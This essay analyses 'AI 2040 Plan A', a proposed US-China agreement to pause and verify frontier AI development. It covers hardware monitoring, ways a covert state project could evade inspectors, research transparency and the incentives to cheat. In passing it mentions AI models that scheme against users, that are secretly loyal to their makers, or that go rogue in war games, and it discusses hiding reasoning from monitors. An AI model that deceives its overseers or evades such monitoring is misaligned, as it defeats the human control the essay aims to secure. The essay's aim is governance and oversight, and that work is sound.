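Network taps and analog sensors avoid some of this difficulty because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. A power meter is simple enough for both sides to take apart. It shows how hard the chips are working but not which jobs they are running, so inspectors compare its readings with the declared jobs. They rerun a sample of those jobs on a separate cluster, estimate how much power the full set should have used, and look for a surplus. In the example above, the surplus would reveal the secret job. Inspectors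 also need to know how efficiently a competent company could have run the declared job, because otherwise the company could blame the surplus on bad engineering. Baker and colleagues list such efficiency estimates among the open research problems.

The last three layers depend on people. Leading AI projects employ many specialists, any of whom might talk, and Baker and colleagues consider these layers the most readily available. They recommend narrow, non-public whistleblower channels, so that employees can report violations without publishing company secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and the AI Futures Project wants to speed up their development. *Plan A* lists this as further work and asks that it be done openly, so that no single government or company controls the technology. Baker and colleagues warn that such detectors could be abused.

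Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and think that any one of them could verify compliance if fully built. The claim of independence seems too optimistic when the cheater is a determined government. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone involved is loyal or afraid. Taps and sensors both rely on a separate cluster that each side trusts, so an attack on that cluster would weaken both. If each of six independent layers had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all of them 1.6 percent of the time. If shared weaknesses reduced the six to three independent layers, the cheater would escape 12.5 percent of the time.

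### How a tap can check data without revealing it

An optical tap splits the light in a fibre-optic cable so that a second device receives a copy of everything the cable carries. Inspectors cannot take the copy away, because it contains customers' conversations and possibly model weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world record only a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code.

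In Cankaya's fuller design, the process has four steps:

1. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, while the data centre's owner keeps the original data.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random and ask for the matching data.
3. The owner puts that data into a sealed computer room inside the facility, where the equipment confirms that it matches the hashes and reruns the work.
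4. The room releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

The owner cannot invent a false record afterwards, because it would not match the hashes, and cannot predict which records the inspectors will pick. If the inspectors check one record in 10,000 and the owner has falsified 50,000, the chance that they miss every false record is about 0.7 percent. Because the inspectors need to catch a cheating government only once, checking takes far fewer resources than trying to prevent every violation.

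*Fides*, an open-source testbed for a related design, simulates a data centre that hides one training step in each period of otherwise legitimate work. Its checks have about a 46 percent chance of detecting the hidden training after one period and more than a 99.7 percent chance after ten. These results come from synthetic records rather than real chips, so they are stronger evidence for the sampling calculations than for the equipment.

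Cankaya argues that inspectors would learn too little from total operation counts, or from the split between training and inference, to check most of the rules governments might want. He proposes recording enough to identify every pass of data through a model. Inspectors could then check which model an owner was running, whether it was on an approved list, and whether people were using it for something the treaty forbids. He aims to keep the cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

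Plan A leaves fewer secrets to protect because companies would already have to publish their methods. The main secrets left would be weights, customers' data and government work. Weights are the easiest of these to guard because they are so large. If hidden signals could carry only a kilobit a second out of the sealed room, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while a page of military plans would take less than a minute.

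### Proving that nobody is training

Inspectors would probably enforce the first-year halt on training through what *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls inference-only verification, meaning proof that chips are only running finished models. The project's supplement "Verification Plan" describes how to add this to existing data centres.

Racks that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while racks that answer questions send mostly text. The supplement therefore proposes that inspectors remove the fast network linking the racks and limit traffic on the slower one that remains. If each rack could send 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, whereas racks in ordinary training exchange updates every few seconds.

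A cheater could respond by sending smaller updates less often. Engineers have already trained models over slow connections by letting each group of chips work alone for a while and then send a compressed update. Suppose a rack sent a 27-gigabyte compressed update for the same model after every five minutes of work. Sending it would take 45 minutes, so training would run about ten times slower. That isn't slow enough, because if China has 9 percent of the world's compute, its monitored chips at a tenth of their normal speed would equal a hidden project with 0.9 percent, well within the range that Plan A treats as worrying. Nobody has measured how well such methods work across the thousands of racks that a leading model needs.

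The supplement therefore adds two checks. Inspectors would periodically wipe each rack's memory and reload it from approved files, which would erase any training progress. They would also record the traffic and rerun samples of it, using a list of approved models and programs. The wipes are not yet practical, since an early test took about a day for one rack and left a large amount of memory unwiped. A rerun may not match the original exactly even when no one has cheated, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different answers.

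When training resumes in 2030, inspectors need to show that it follows the declared plan. In one approach, the company saves snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors choose two consecutive snapshots, rerun the training between them, and check that the result matches the second. Baker and colleagues note that a company might design its code or data to pass such partial checks while doing something else, and call for tests to detect this. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research should help, because outside experts could also read the code.

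### How much of this works today

Harack and colleagues give the most useful overall assessment because they assume conditions that make verification difficult: companies can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and governments use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential checks.

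They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, and judge that rules for mobile military systems could be verified only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years. Plan A's inspectors could monitor the data centre that trained a drone's software but not track the drone itself, so an agreement that restricted military AI after it left the data centre would need other evidence.

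The United Nations brief is more optimistic than the Oxford report. It lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and compliance with safety evaluations as things inspectors could verify now or soon. The assessments differ partly because the Oxford report requires checks that work against a state determined to cheat, while a cooperative company could already demonstrate much of what the brief lists. Plan A needs the stricter standard because it assumes that both governments might cheat. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years.

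Engineers have begun building parts of the monitoring system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success because they are developing it. Even so, Amodo gave low grades to most of the 17 areas of engineering that the approach needs. According to *Fides*, it rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track.

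Some of the gaps are basic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, asks whether a fibre's signal will need amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether factories can make enough taps for a modern cluster's traffic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* aims to put a complete system in a working data centre and pay attackers to try to break it. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that two hostile governments could rely on the equipment is only a reasonable engineering forecast.

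### Whether this amounts to mass surveillance

Alexander also responds on Astral Codex Ten to critics who see a "global panopticon" in Plan A. He argues that the rules cover specialised AI chips, not people's laptops and phones, although enough consumer devices linked together could in principle train a model. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. He compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. He also notes that the Trump administration imposed several similar rules on chipmakers in January 2026, including a requirement to check customers' identities, and that hardly anyone objected.

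Alexander concedes that the plan has drawbacks. He thinks the AI chip industry would go from roughly average regulation to being among the most heavily regulated 5 percent of industries, though the estimates he collected vary widely. Companies could no longer train new models with public weights. Governments might also have to tax consumer hardware for a time if enough of it were produced to be useful for training.

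His reply works well against the claim that inspectors would search people's homes, but it is weaker on what happens inside the data centres, where much of people's work and private conversation may soon take place. Alexander says Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, so companies would not keep users' conversations. But Cankaya's design requires the owner to keep the original data so that inspectors can ask for samples later. A company could delete the data only after a short audit period, perhaps a few days. The published proposals need to specify how long that period is and who may see the data during it.

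The power to switch chips off is also a danger. Alexander expects the chips eventually to have software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. If hospitals, banks and armies depend on those chips, either government could threaten to shut down the other's. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. But joint approval would let a cheating government veto its own punishment. Plan A could reduce the risk by limiting the switch to training, so that neither side could shut down services people were already using.

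The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would be more intrusive than Plan A. Its limit of 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would apply to many university laboratories, while Plan A's declarations begin at about $18 million. The treaty would also track the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do advanced AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon, and even they should want the powers to expire if it does not arrive.

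### The people who read the instruments

Critics also object that hardware can show what a chip did but not whether officials will act honestly on the evidence. The scenario's own appendix on failures supports this objection. In several of the failures it describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee or approve a safety case because they want it to succeed. In one, a leader decides to scale up AI and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

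Ambiguous evidence makes such behaviour easier. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. False alarms will destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater can always blame the equipment if they accept every excuse. He expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms daily. He cites the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

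The two governments could settle part of this in advance. Tests at honest sites would establish the normal error rate, and inspectors would investigate only when a site exceeded it. A cheater could still hide below that rate, but if it were one in a million, the cheater could falsify only about a millionth of the work, far too little to train a large model. The agreement could specify what happens after an alarm. For example, the owner might have a week to explain the mismatch and then have to let inspectors see the affected racks. If the explanation failed, the owner would lose permission to train on those racks. Officials could still refuse to follow the procedure, but they would have to do so openly.

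## How far a hidden project could get

Plan A assumes that some chips will escape the count and that a government might use them for a covert project, an AI programme hidden from inspectors. The plan can still work if such a project is too slow to reach superintelligence before 2040. One supplement, "Covert AI Projects", estimates how many chips a government could hide, and another, "Takeoff Forecast", models how fast AI improves with a given amount of compute and research.

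One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement took this branch to mean that the covert project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader found these dates baffling because the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. So the covert project seems to need more than ten years for one year's work, even though it can read everyone else's published research.

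### How much less compute a covert project would have

Plan A replies that compute is a key driver of AI progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. In the branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute used for AI research worldwide before the deal.

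Those 100 million chips were divided among companies, so the gap between a covert project and any one company is smaller. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario, a member of the team says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If the project had 500,000 H100-equivalents, a leading company would have had about 15 million.

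Research slows by a smaller factor than compute falls. In METR's forecasting model, research output depends on compute raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 0.5, a project with 1/200 of the compute works √200, or about 14, times more slowly, so one year's work started in 2030 takes until 2044. That matches the date in the branch, but partly by luck, because the result depends heavily on ζ. The same work takes about 8 years if ζ is 0.4 and about 24 years if ζ is 0.6.

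The number of hidden chips is also uncertain. The table applies the calculation, with ζ at 0.5, to four figures that the authors and Alexander have used.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Where the figure comes from | Years needed for one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The scenario's covert-project branch | 14 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | Median given by a co-author | 10 |
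| 1.5 million | 0.75% | Median given in discussion of the supplement | 8 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | Alexander's upper limit | 6 |

The 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, and the 500,000 figure is an assumption made for one story. The co-author's median appears in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post defending some of the plan's odder features. Alexander's claim of "somewhere north of a decade" on Astral Codex Ten is about a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, six times as much as the project in the branch has. Both versions could be right only if extra chips help a covert project very little, which would weaken the argument that a lack of compute holds it back.

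The assumption of half a million chips is also not especially pessimistic, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher.

The team does not consider the danger negligible. The comment that gives the 30-fold gap also gives about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would build AI matching top experts before 2040 without being detected. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk at around 20 percent. That estimate is higher even though it allows for the possibility that neither government tries, perhaps because it also counts projects that get far enough ahead to force the other governments to act. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, calls the guesses about how much compute a covert project would need plausible but uncertain, and its author became more nervous about covert projects after reading them.

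Chips wear out, which should slow a covert project further. One commenter believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a government that hid 500,000 chips in 2029 would need to replace nearly all of them twice before 2044, and each replacement would have to get past the auditors in the factories. The government could make its chips last longer by running them less, but that would slow the research.

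A long project also gives investigators more time to find it. In the scenario, the governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors that work on people and better ways to monitor chips. Plan A puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three and says that the proposal does not depend on them. Without new technology, it still rates the discovery of a project this size as very likely, but with less confidence.

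### Why the plan lets compute grow

The calculations so far assume that the covert project has to make its own discoveries, but it could also use published ones. A better training method, once published, would be as useful in a hidden data centre as in a monitored one, whereas the project couldn't use a new chip installed in a monitored data centre. This is one of the main reasons the governments in Plan A prefer larger training runs to better methods.

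The pace of those improvements could decide whether the plan works. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project with 1/30 of a leading company's compute could after about three years train the model that company could have trained when the deal began. If regulators halved the pace, so that methods became about 1.7 times as efficient each year, it would take six years. At a quarter of the pace, it would take twelve. The project would still have to go beyond that model, but it could skip some of the work if it started with a copy of an existing one.

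Companies could also use growth in compute to pay what the co-author calls a safety tax. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people and other AIs check it for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to check. If the two governments banned such models, companies could use extra chips to reach the same capability with models that reason in words.

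The extra chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed and their owners began to race, a problem that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines. Some critics would therefore restrict chips and leave algorithms alone. One commenter under the announcement thinks heavy limits on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many of the futures he considers. Someone replied that this is one of about five plans competing with the published one. Limits on chips would be easier to enforce, but algorithms would keep improving, and a covert project could use any improvement that leaked.

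### Research transparency

Plan A would go further than tolerating leaks by requiring companies to publish their training code and algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares this rule, called total research transparency, with two more secretive arrangements. In the more open of the two, selected auditors and researchers see everything but live in long-term isolation and send out only agreed information. In the stricter one, almost no information gets out.

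| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress a covert project can use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

(The post labels the first column of percentages as the share defended, but its totals add up only if that is the share that leaks.)

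The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project can benefit from another group's training compute only by stealing the finished weights. Under total research transparency, it would get 67 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the second, or about 38 percent of all progress. If algorithms and data supplied three quarters of the progress, that total would rise to 53 percent. If they supplied one quarter, it would fall to 24 percent, which is still about twice the roughly 12.5 percent that would leak under filtered transparency. Under either arrangement, a covert project gets less as compute's share of progress grows.

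A covert project cannot copy everything it reads about, so less than 100 percent of algorithmic progress leaks. A new model design is easy to describe in a paper, but a huge library of training exercises or software tuned to particular chips is harder to copy. The percentages are one person's rough, untested estimates, partly taken from Plan A's transparency supplement.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for openness from experience. METR had recently questioned several AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of their systems. Its staff had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a few people at METR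 could discuss the material, and when a wider group saw it, they raised points the first group had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

If companies published their research, Cotra argues, outside scientists could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Regulators could also write simpler rules. A rule against training a model to hide its reasoning would not need to define every borderline case, because researchers at rival companies could read the code and object. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal to the company, which would matter a great deal if armies and governments used that model. Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and that the United States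 would lose much of its lead over China. She expects that METR will probably have to work towards something more limited.

Openness might also weaken the incentive to do safety research, since rivals could use the results for free. The co-author suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a government that starts with secrecy can open up later. One commenter adds that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and people already have copies of those models on their own machines.

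### Who would hold back the algorithms

Plan A predicts that transparency will slow research by itself, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. This argument applies better to investors than to researchers, many of whom want to publish. In a podcast interview, the host suggested to Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, that open publication might attract talented people to AI companies, as it had at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. According to a comment under the announcement, Dean found this compelling and conceded that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

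Regulators would then have to decide which research to stop. Another commenter doubts that they could, and imagines India's leading AI company publishing a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. The Indian regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, though it does no better on standard tests, and they complain that the paper is too vague to reproduce. America's AI safety institute has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. European and American companies have probably copied the method by the time the institute has begun talks with India.

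A month later, researchers find signs that the new technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their users. After another month, the institute reports this to the president, who is also dealing with a war in the Middle East. He then has to persuade other world leaders to reverse a popular improvement because of one worrying measurement. The commenter thinks this kind of regulation would slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

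Greater openness would solve part of this problem, because outsiders who could read the company's training code would not need to reconstruct its method from a vague paper. But total research transparency, as the co-author describes it, lets companies keep some kinds of data secret, and the Indian company's improvement came from data. The commenter concedes that AI assistants could help a small agency read thousands of papers. They could not, however, make a president willing to risk a diplomatic crisis over ambiguous evidence.

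Governments could instead require approval before a company used any new method in a large training run. They would then not need to prove that a method was dangerous, but they would also delay useful work, including safety research. Plan A acknowledges that solving alignment would probably produce some algorithmic progress as a side effect. If the commenter is right about the factor of two, a project with a 30-fold disadvantage could train the leading models of 2029 by about 2036.

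### A method that needs few chips

Governments could measure and respond to gradual improvement, but a sudden discovery could leave them no time. Another critic in the discussion expects researchers to find and publish a learning method so efficient that modest hardware can run a superhuman AI. The critic quotes Steve Byrnes, who thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch. Limits on giant data centres would do almost nothing to stop them.

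The human brain learns from far less data than a language model does, which suggests that much more efficient AI methods may be possible. One reader of the plan assumes that running a brain would take about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do. If that is right, and somebody discovered how to use chips as efficiently as the brain, the 500,000 chips in the covert-project branch could run half a million human-level minds. However, estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and finding an efficient method is much harder than knowing that one exists.

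Plan A considers such a discovery unlikely because people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and sudden advances that work with little compute have been rare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports this view on the size of past advances. It estimates that mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, brought a gain of two or perhaps three times. It also describes a mistake in how companies scaled up their models, which lasted until 2022 partly because finding it required many expensive training runs.

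Many advances also work better with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Using the Transformer was equivalent to having six times as much compute in a training run of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much in a run of 10^17. A university laboratory that copied a leading company's methods might therefore gain much less from them than the company did.

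This helps much less against a government. At 40 percent utilisation, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than 400 times Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A covert project of that size could use most methods that depend on scale. Evidence from past language models is also a weak answer to the critic's main worry, which is a different way of learning.

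Plan A says such discoveries would be more worrying if there were a reason to think the plan increases the effort going into them. One reason is that, in the scenario, billions of AIs at the level of top experts work on alignment from 2035. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he hopes they will replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI. Researchers looking for a design they can prove safe might also find one that needs far fewer chips. The governments could require those AIs to report such a finding before publishing it, but that would be an exception to total research transparency.

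The critic would make secrecy the rule instead of the exception. Researchers with security clearances would share advanced methods only with each other, and Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories. The critic cites as a precedent the US government's control of military radar research since the Second World War. Publication has sped up AI, most famously when Google researchers described the Transformer in a public paper.

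Another commenter replies that secrecy would keep a dangerous method from everyone except the two governments best able to run a covert project. Both would know how to build a superintelligence with few chips, and neither could be sure that the other had refrained. The critic accepts this, but still values secrecy, mainly because it would buy time. Plan A says that limits on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though it is open to stricter rules if governments have the will to impose them. A narrow rule requiring companies to delay publishing any method that greatly reduces the compute needed for dangerous AI would keep most of the benefits that Cotra describes.

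### Phones and laptops

A more efficient training method would also make ordinary computers a concern. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander relays the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He thinks a government could barely manage this and could not do it secretly. Consumer devices have too little memory and exchange data too slowly to train a model as well as their raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run across separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with AI chips.

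The estimate depends on how many devices exist. If people owned twice as many equally powerful ones, training the same model would take only 2.5 to 5 percent of them. Alexander writes that consumer hardware would reach about twice its present level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Under the plan, either governments would then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or manufacturers would redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, which would make a cap on those chips unnecessary.

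Better training methods could reduce the share of devices needed much faster than extra devices would. If methods kept improving threefold a year, training the same model would take 0.2 to 0.4 percent of today's devices after three years. Even at a quarter of that pace, the share would fall to 0.3 to 0.6 percent after ten years, and doubling the number of devices would halve it again. A government might assemble that many without attracting attention, especially if it made the devices itself. The trigger for limits on consumer hardware should therefore depend on how efficient training has become as well as on how many devices people own. Redesigning the chips would have to start years before the trigger is reached, because people keep their old phones and laptops.

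## Why the two governments would agree and keep to it

Inspectors can count chips and check data centres only while both governments let them in. Plan A needs that access from 2029 to 2040, during which Americans will elect a president at least twice. Both governments therefore need reasons to sign the agreement, and reasons not to cheat or withdraw when their leaders change.

### What each side would gain and give up

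Kokotajlo's case for the deal, which he made to 80,000 Hours, starts with a danger both governments share. He argues that nobody can reliably control advanced AI now, and that if the race continues, AI is more likely than not to turn on people. An official who doubts this might still want a deal for two other reasons. A president or chief executive in command of a superintelligence could end American democracy from within, which nobody could do with a nuclear arsenal. A country that saw its rival about to get a superintelligence might also go to war to prevent it. Only the few people who might end up in command of one have much to gain from racing, and even they can't be sure of winning.

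Kokotajlo concedes that China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously yet, and that they probably believe time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw enough incidents of AI misbehaving, or if they concluded that America's larger stock of chips would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. The deal would then give them what Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls an "enforced tie", which is better than losing.

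To get that tie, the United States would give up most of its lead in algorithms through research transparency. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, though he assumes that Chinese spies already steal much of the same information. He says that the United States would keep its lead in compute, but that lead would shrink. According to Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent, so the American lead over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

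Kokotajlo leaves the exact shares to negotiators. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead can more easily believe that everything is going well.

### Whether any terms would satisfy both

Several critics doubt that any terms could leave both governments better off. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the argument that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. A split of 35 to 20 would enshrine it. China has shown the same reluctance over nuclear weapons. *Post New START* (2026), a Belfer Center slide presentation on arms control, notes that China doesn't want to be formally locked into an inferior position, although it would like limits on American missile defences.

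Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, and doubts that even a very cooperative American government could offer equality without getting a lot in return. But he thinks governments often make concessions that looked impossible until they signed. Few people in January 2020 expected lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments. Kokotajlo's example is the US-Soviet alliance, which nobody was considering until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

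*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay by a critic of the plan, questions whether China would feel any need to sign. It estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, power plants, industrial robots and drones. The critic isn't sure that the gap will grow, that eight months would be decisive, or that Beijing would recognise the danger if it were. Kokotajlo replied under the essay that if China caught up, his argument for why it would sign would be much weaker, but the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This suggests that both governments would want a deal at the same time only if each feared it was losing or both feared the AI itself.

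The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their restrictions, and that AI regulation would probably hurt the United States more than China. China's record is a weaker objection to Plan A than to a trade agreement, because American inspectors would be inside the Chinese data centres, but it is still a good reason not to publish the algorithms before the inspectors have arrived.

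The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most start a few months before AI automates AI research. In a fair number of them, the American and Chinese players agree to unplug their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue, when it is too late. In about ten other games, the players began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. The games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that a deal is much more likely to work if it is reached early.

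Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has suggested that people who disagree about how fast AI is moving could commit now to a list of events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Sceptics could accept the list because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

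### How the two sides would settle disputes

The critical essay's main objection is that Plan A explains in detail how each country would watch the other's chips and how each could destroy them, but not how the two would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills after its release. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't simply win.

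Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and still think they chose well. He would welcome a better procedure, but considers openness and case-by-case bargaining a big improvement on the present. That is a fair comparison with having no deal, but it does not help a Chinese or American official decide whether to sign. The official would be accepting a definite new danger to the economy in return for protection from an uncertain one. The critic also suspects that the gap is not accidental, because any procedure that suited one government would tend not to suit the other.

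The governments would also have to agree on when to raise the capability ceiling. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys existing treaties and finds it unclear under what conditions an AI agreement should relax its limits. Plan A would raise the ceiling when regulators have high confidence in safety, but two rivals can easily disagree about whether that standard has been met.

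A commenter under the critical essay has the opposite worry, that the governments would agree too well. The commenter argues that any plan that spreads power widely has a similar version without the protections for everyone else, and that the governments would prefer that version. For instance, they could keep the inspections but drop the privacy rules for users. Kokotajlo accepts that AI tends to concentrate power but argues that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator.

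### Where talks stand

At the end of 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China published a global action plan for AI that called for international cooperation on development and regulation. None of these steps involved inspections or limits on chips.

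Nuclear arms control, which supplies most of Plan A's precedents, has weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now wants a multilateral approach, with China's involvement a key priority. If China refuses limits on nuclear weapons because it has fewer of them, it will probably object to limits on chips for the same reason.

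Kokotajlo finds some hope in how fast the administration changed its policy. It had dismissed all AI regulation as harmful, then used an export-control order to stop deployment of a Claude model. He also thinks Chinese officials would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted costly limits on its own companies.

### When cheating pays

Once both governments have signed, each has to decide whether to run a covert project. Suppose inspectors would detect the project with probability d. If they miss it, the government gains G. If they catch it, the government loses L, which covers sanctions, lost access to chips and perhaps a new arms race. On average, cheating pays when

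(1 − d) × G > d × L

which is the same as saying that G must be more than d / (1 − d) times L. At d = 0.7 the gain has to exceed about 2.3 times the loss. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three quantities.

| Chance of detection | Gain needed for cheating to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the loss |
| 70% | 2.3 × the loss |
| 90% | 9 × the loss |
| 99% | 99 × the loss |

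Better verification deters cheating most when verification is already good. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 70 percent roughly doubles the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies that gain by eleven.

The chance of detection also depends on how long a covert project lasts, so anything that slows the project makes it less tempting to start. If investigators have an 11 percent chance of finding it in any one year, they have about a 69 percent chance over ten years. If published algorithms let the project finish in five years, the chance falls to 44 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 0.8 times the loss.

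A large military gain would make cheating harder to deter. If a government believed that secretly building superintelligence would let it dominate its rival for good, G might be 100 times L, and only a detection rate above 99 percent would deter it. Verification can still help by making a secret project less likely to succeed. If a project with few chips had only a 10 percent chance of reaching superintelligence, its expected gain would be ten times the loss, and a detection rate of 91 percent would be enough. The case study of the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is a reason not to assume such high rates. Iran's illegal nuclear programme came to light in 2002, more than thirty years after Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

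A leader who fears that the AI may not obey has less to gain from cheating. Suppose a leader values a secret superintelligence at 6L if it obeys and expects to lose 4L if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain is only L, and at d = 0.7 the leader should not cheat. A leader certain of control would expect to gain 6L and would cheat. Evidence of misalignment could therefore do as much as better sensors to keep both governments in the deal.

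Fear of the rival raises the gain from cheating. Suppose G is twice L, so that cheating is not worthwhile at d = 0.7. Now suppose the government also sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and expects that falling behind would mean a loss of five times L. Protection against that loss is worth 20 percent of 5L, or another L. If a covert project provides it, the total gain rises to three times L and cheating becomes worthwhile. Each side could start a covert project for this reason even if neither wanted to dominate the other. Verification therefore has to convince each government that its rival is honest, as well as deter it from cheating through the risk of exposure.

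Kokotajlo points out that, because of smuggling, China might want to comply and be unable to prove it, since its government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are. American officials would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret laboratory. For this reason he would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

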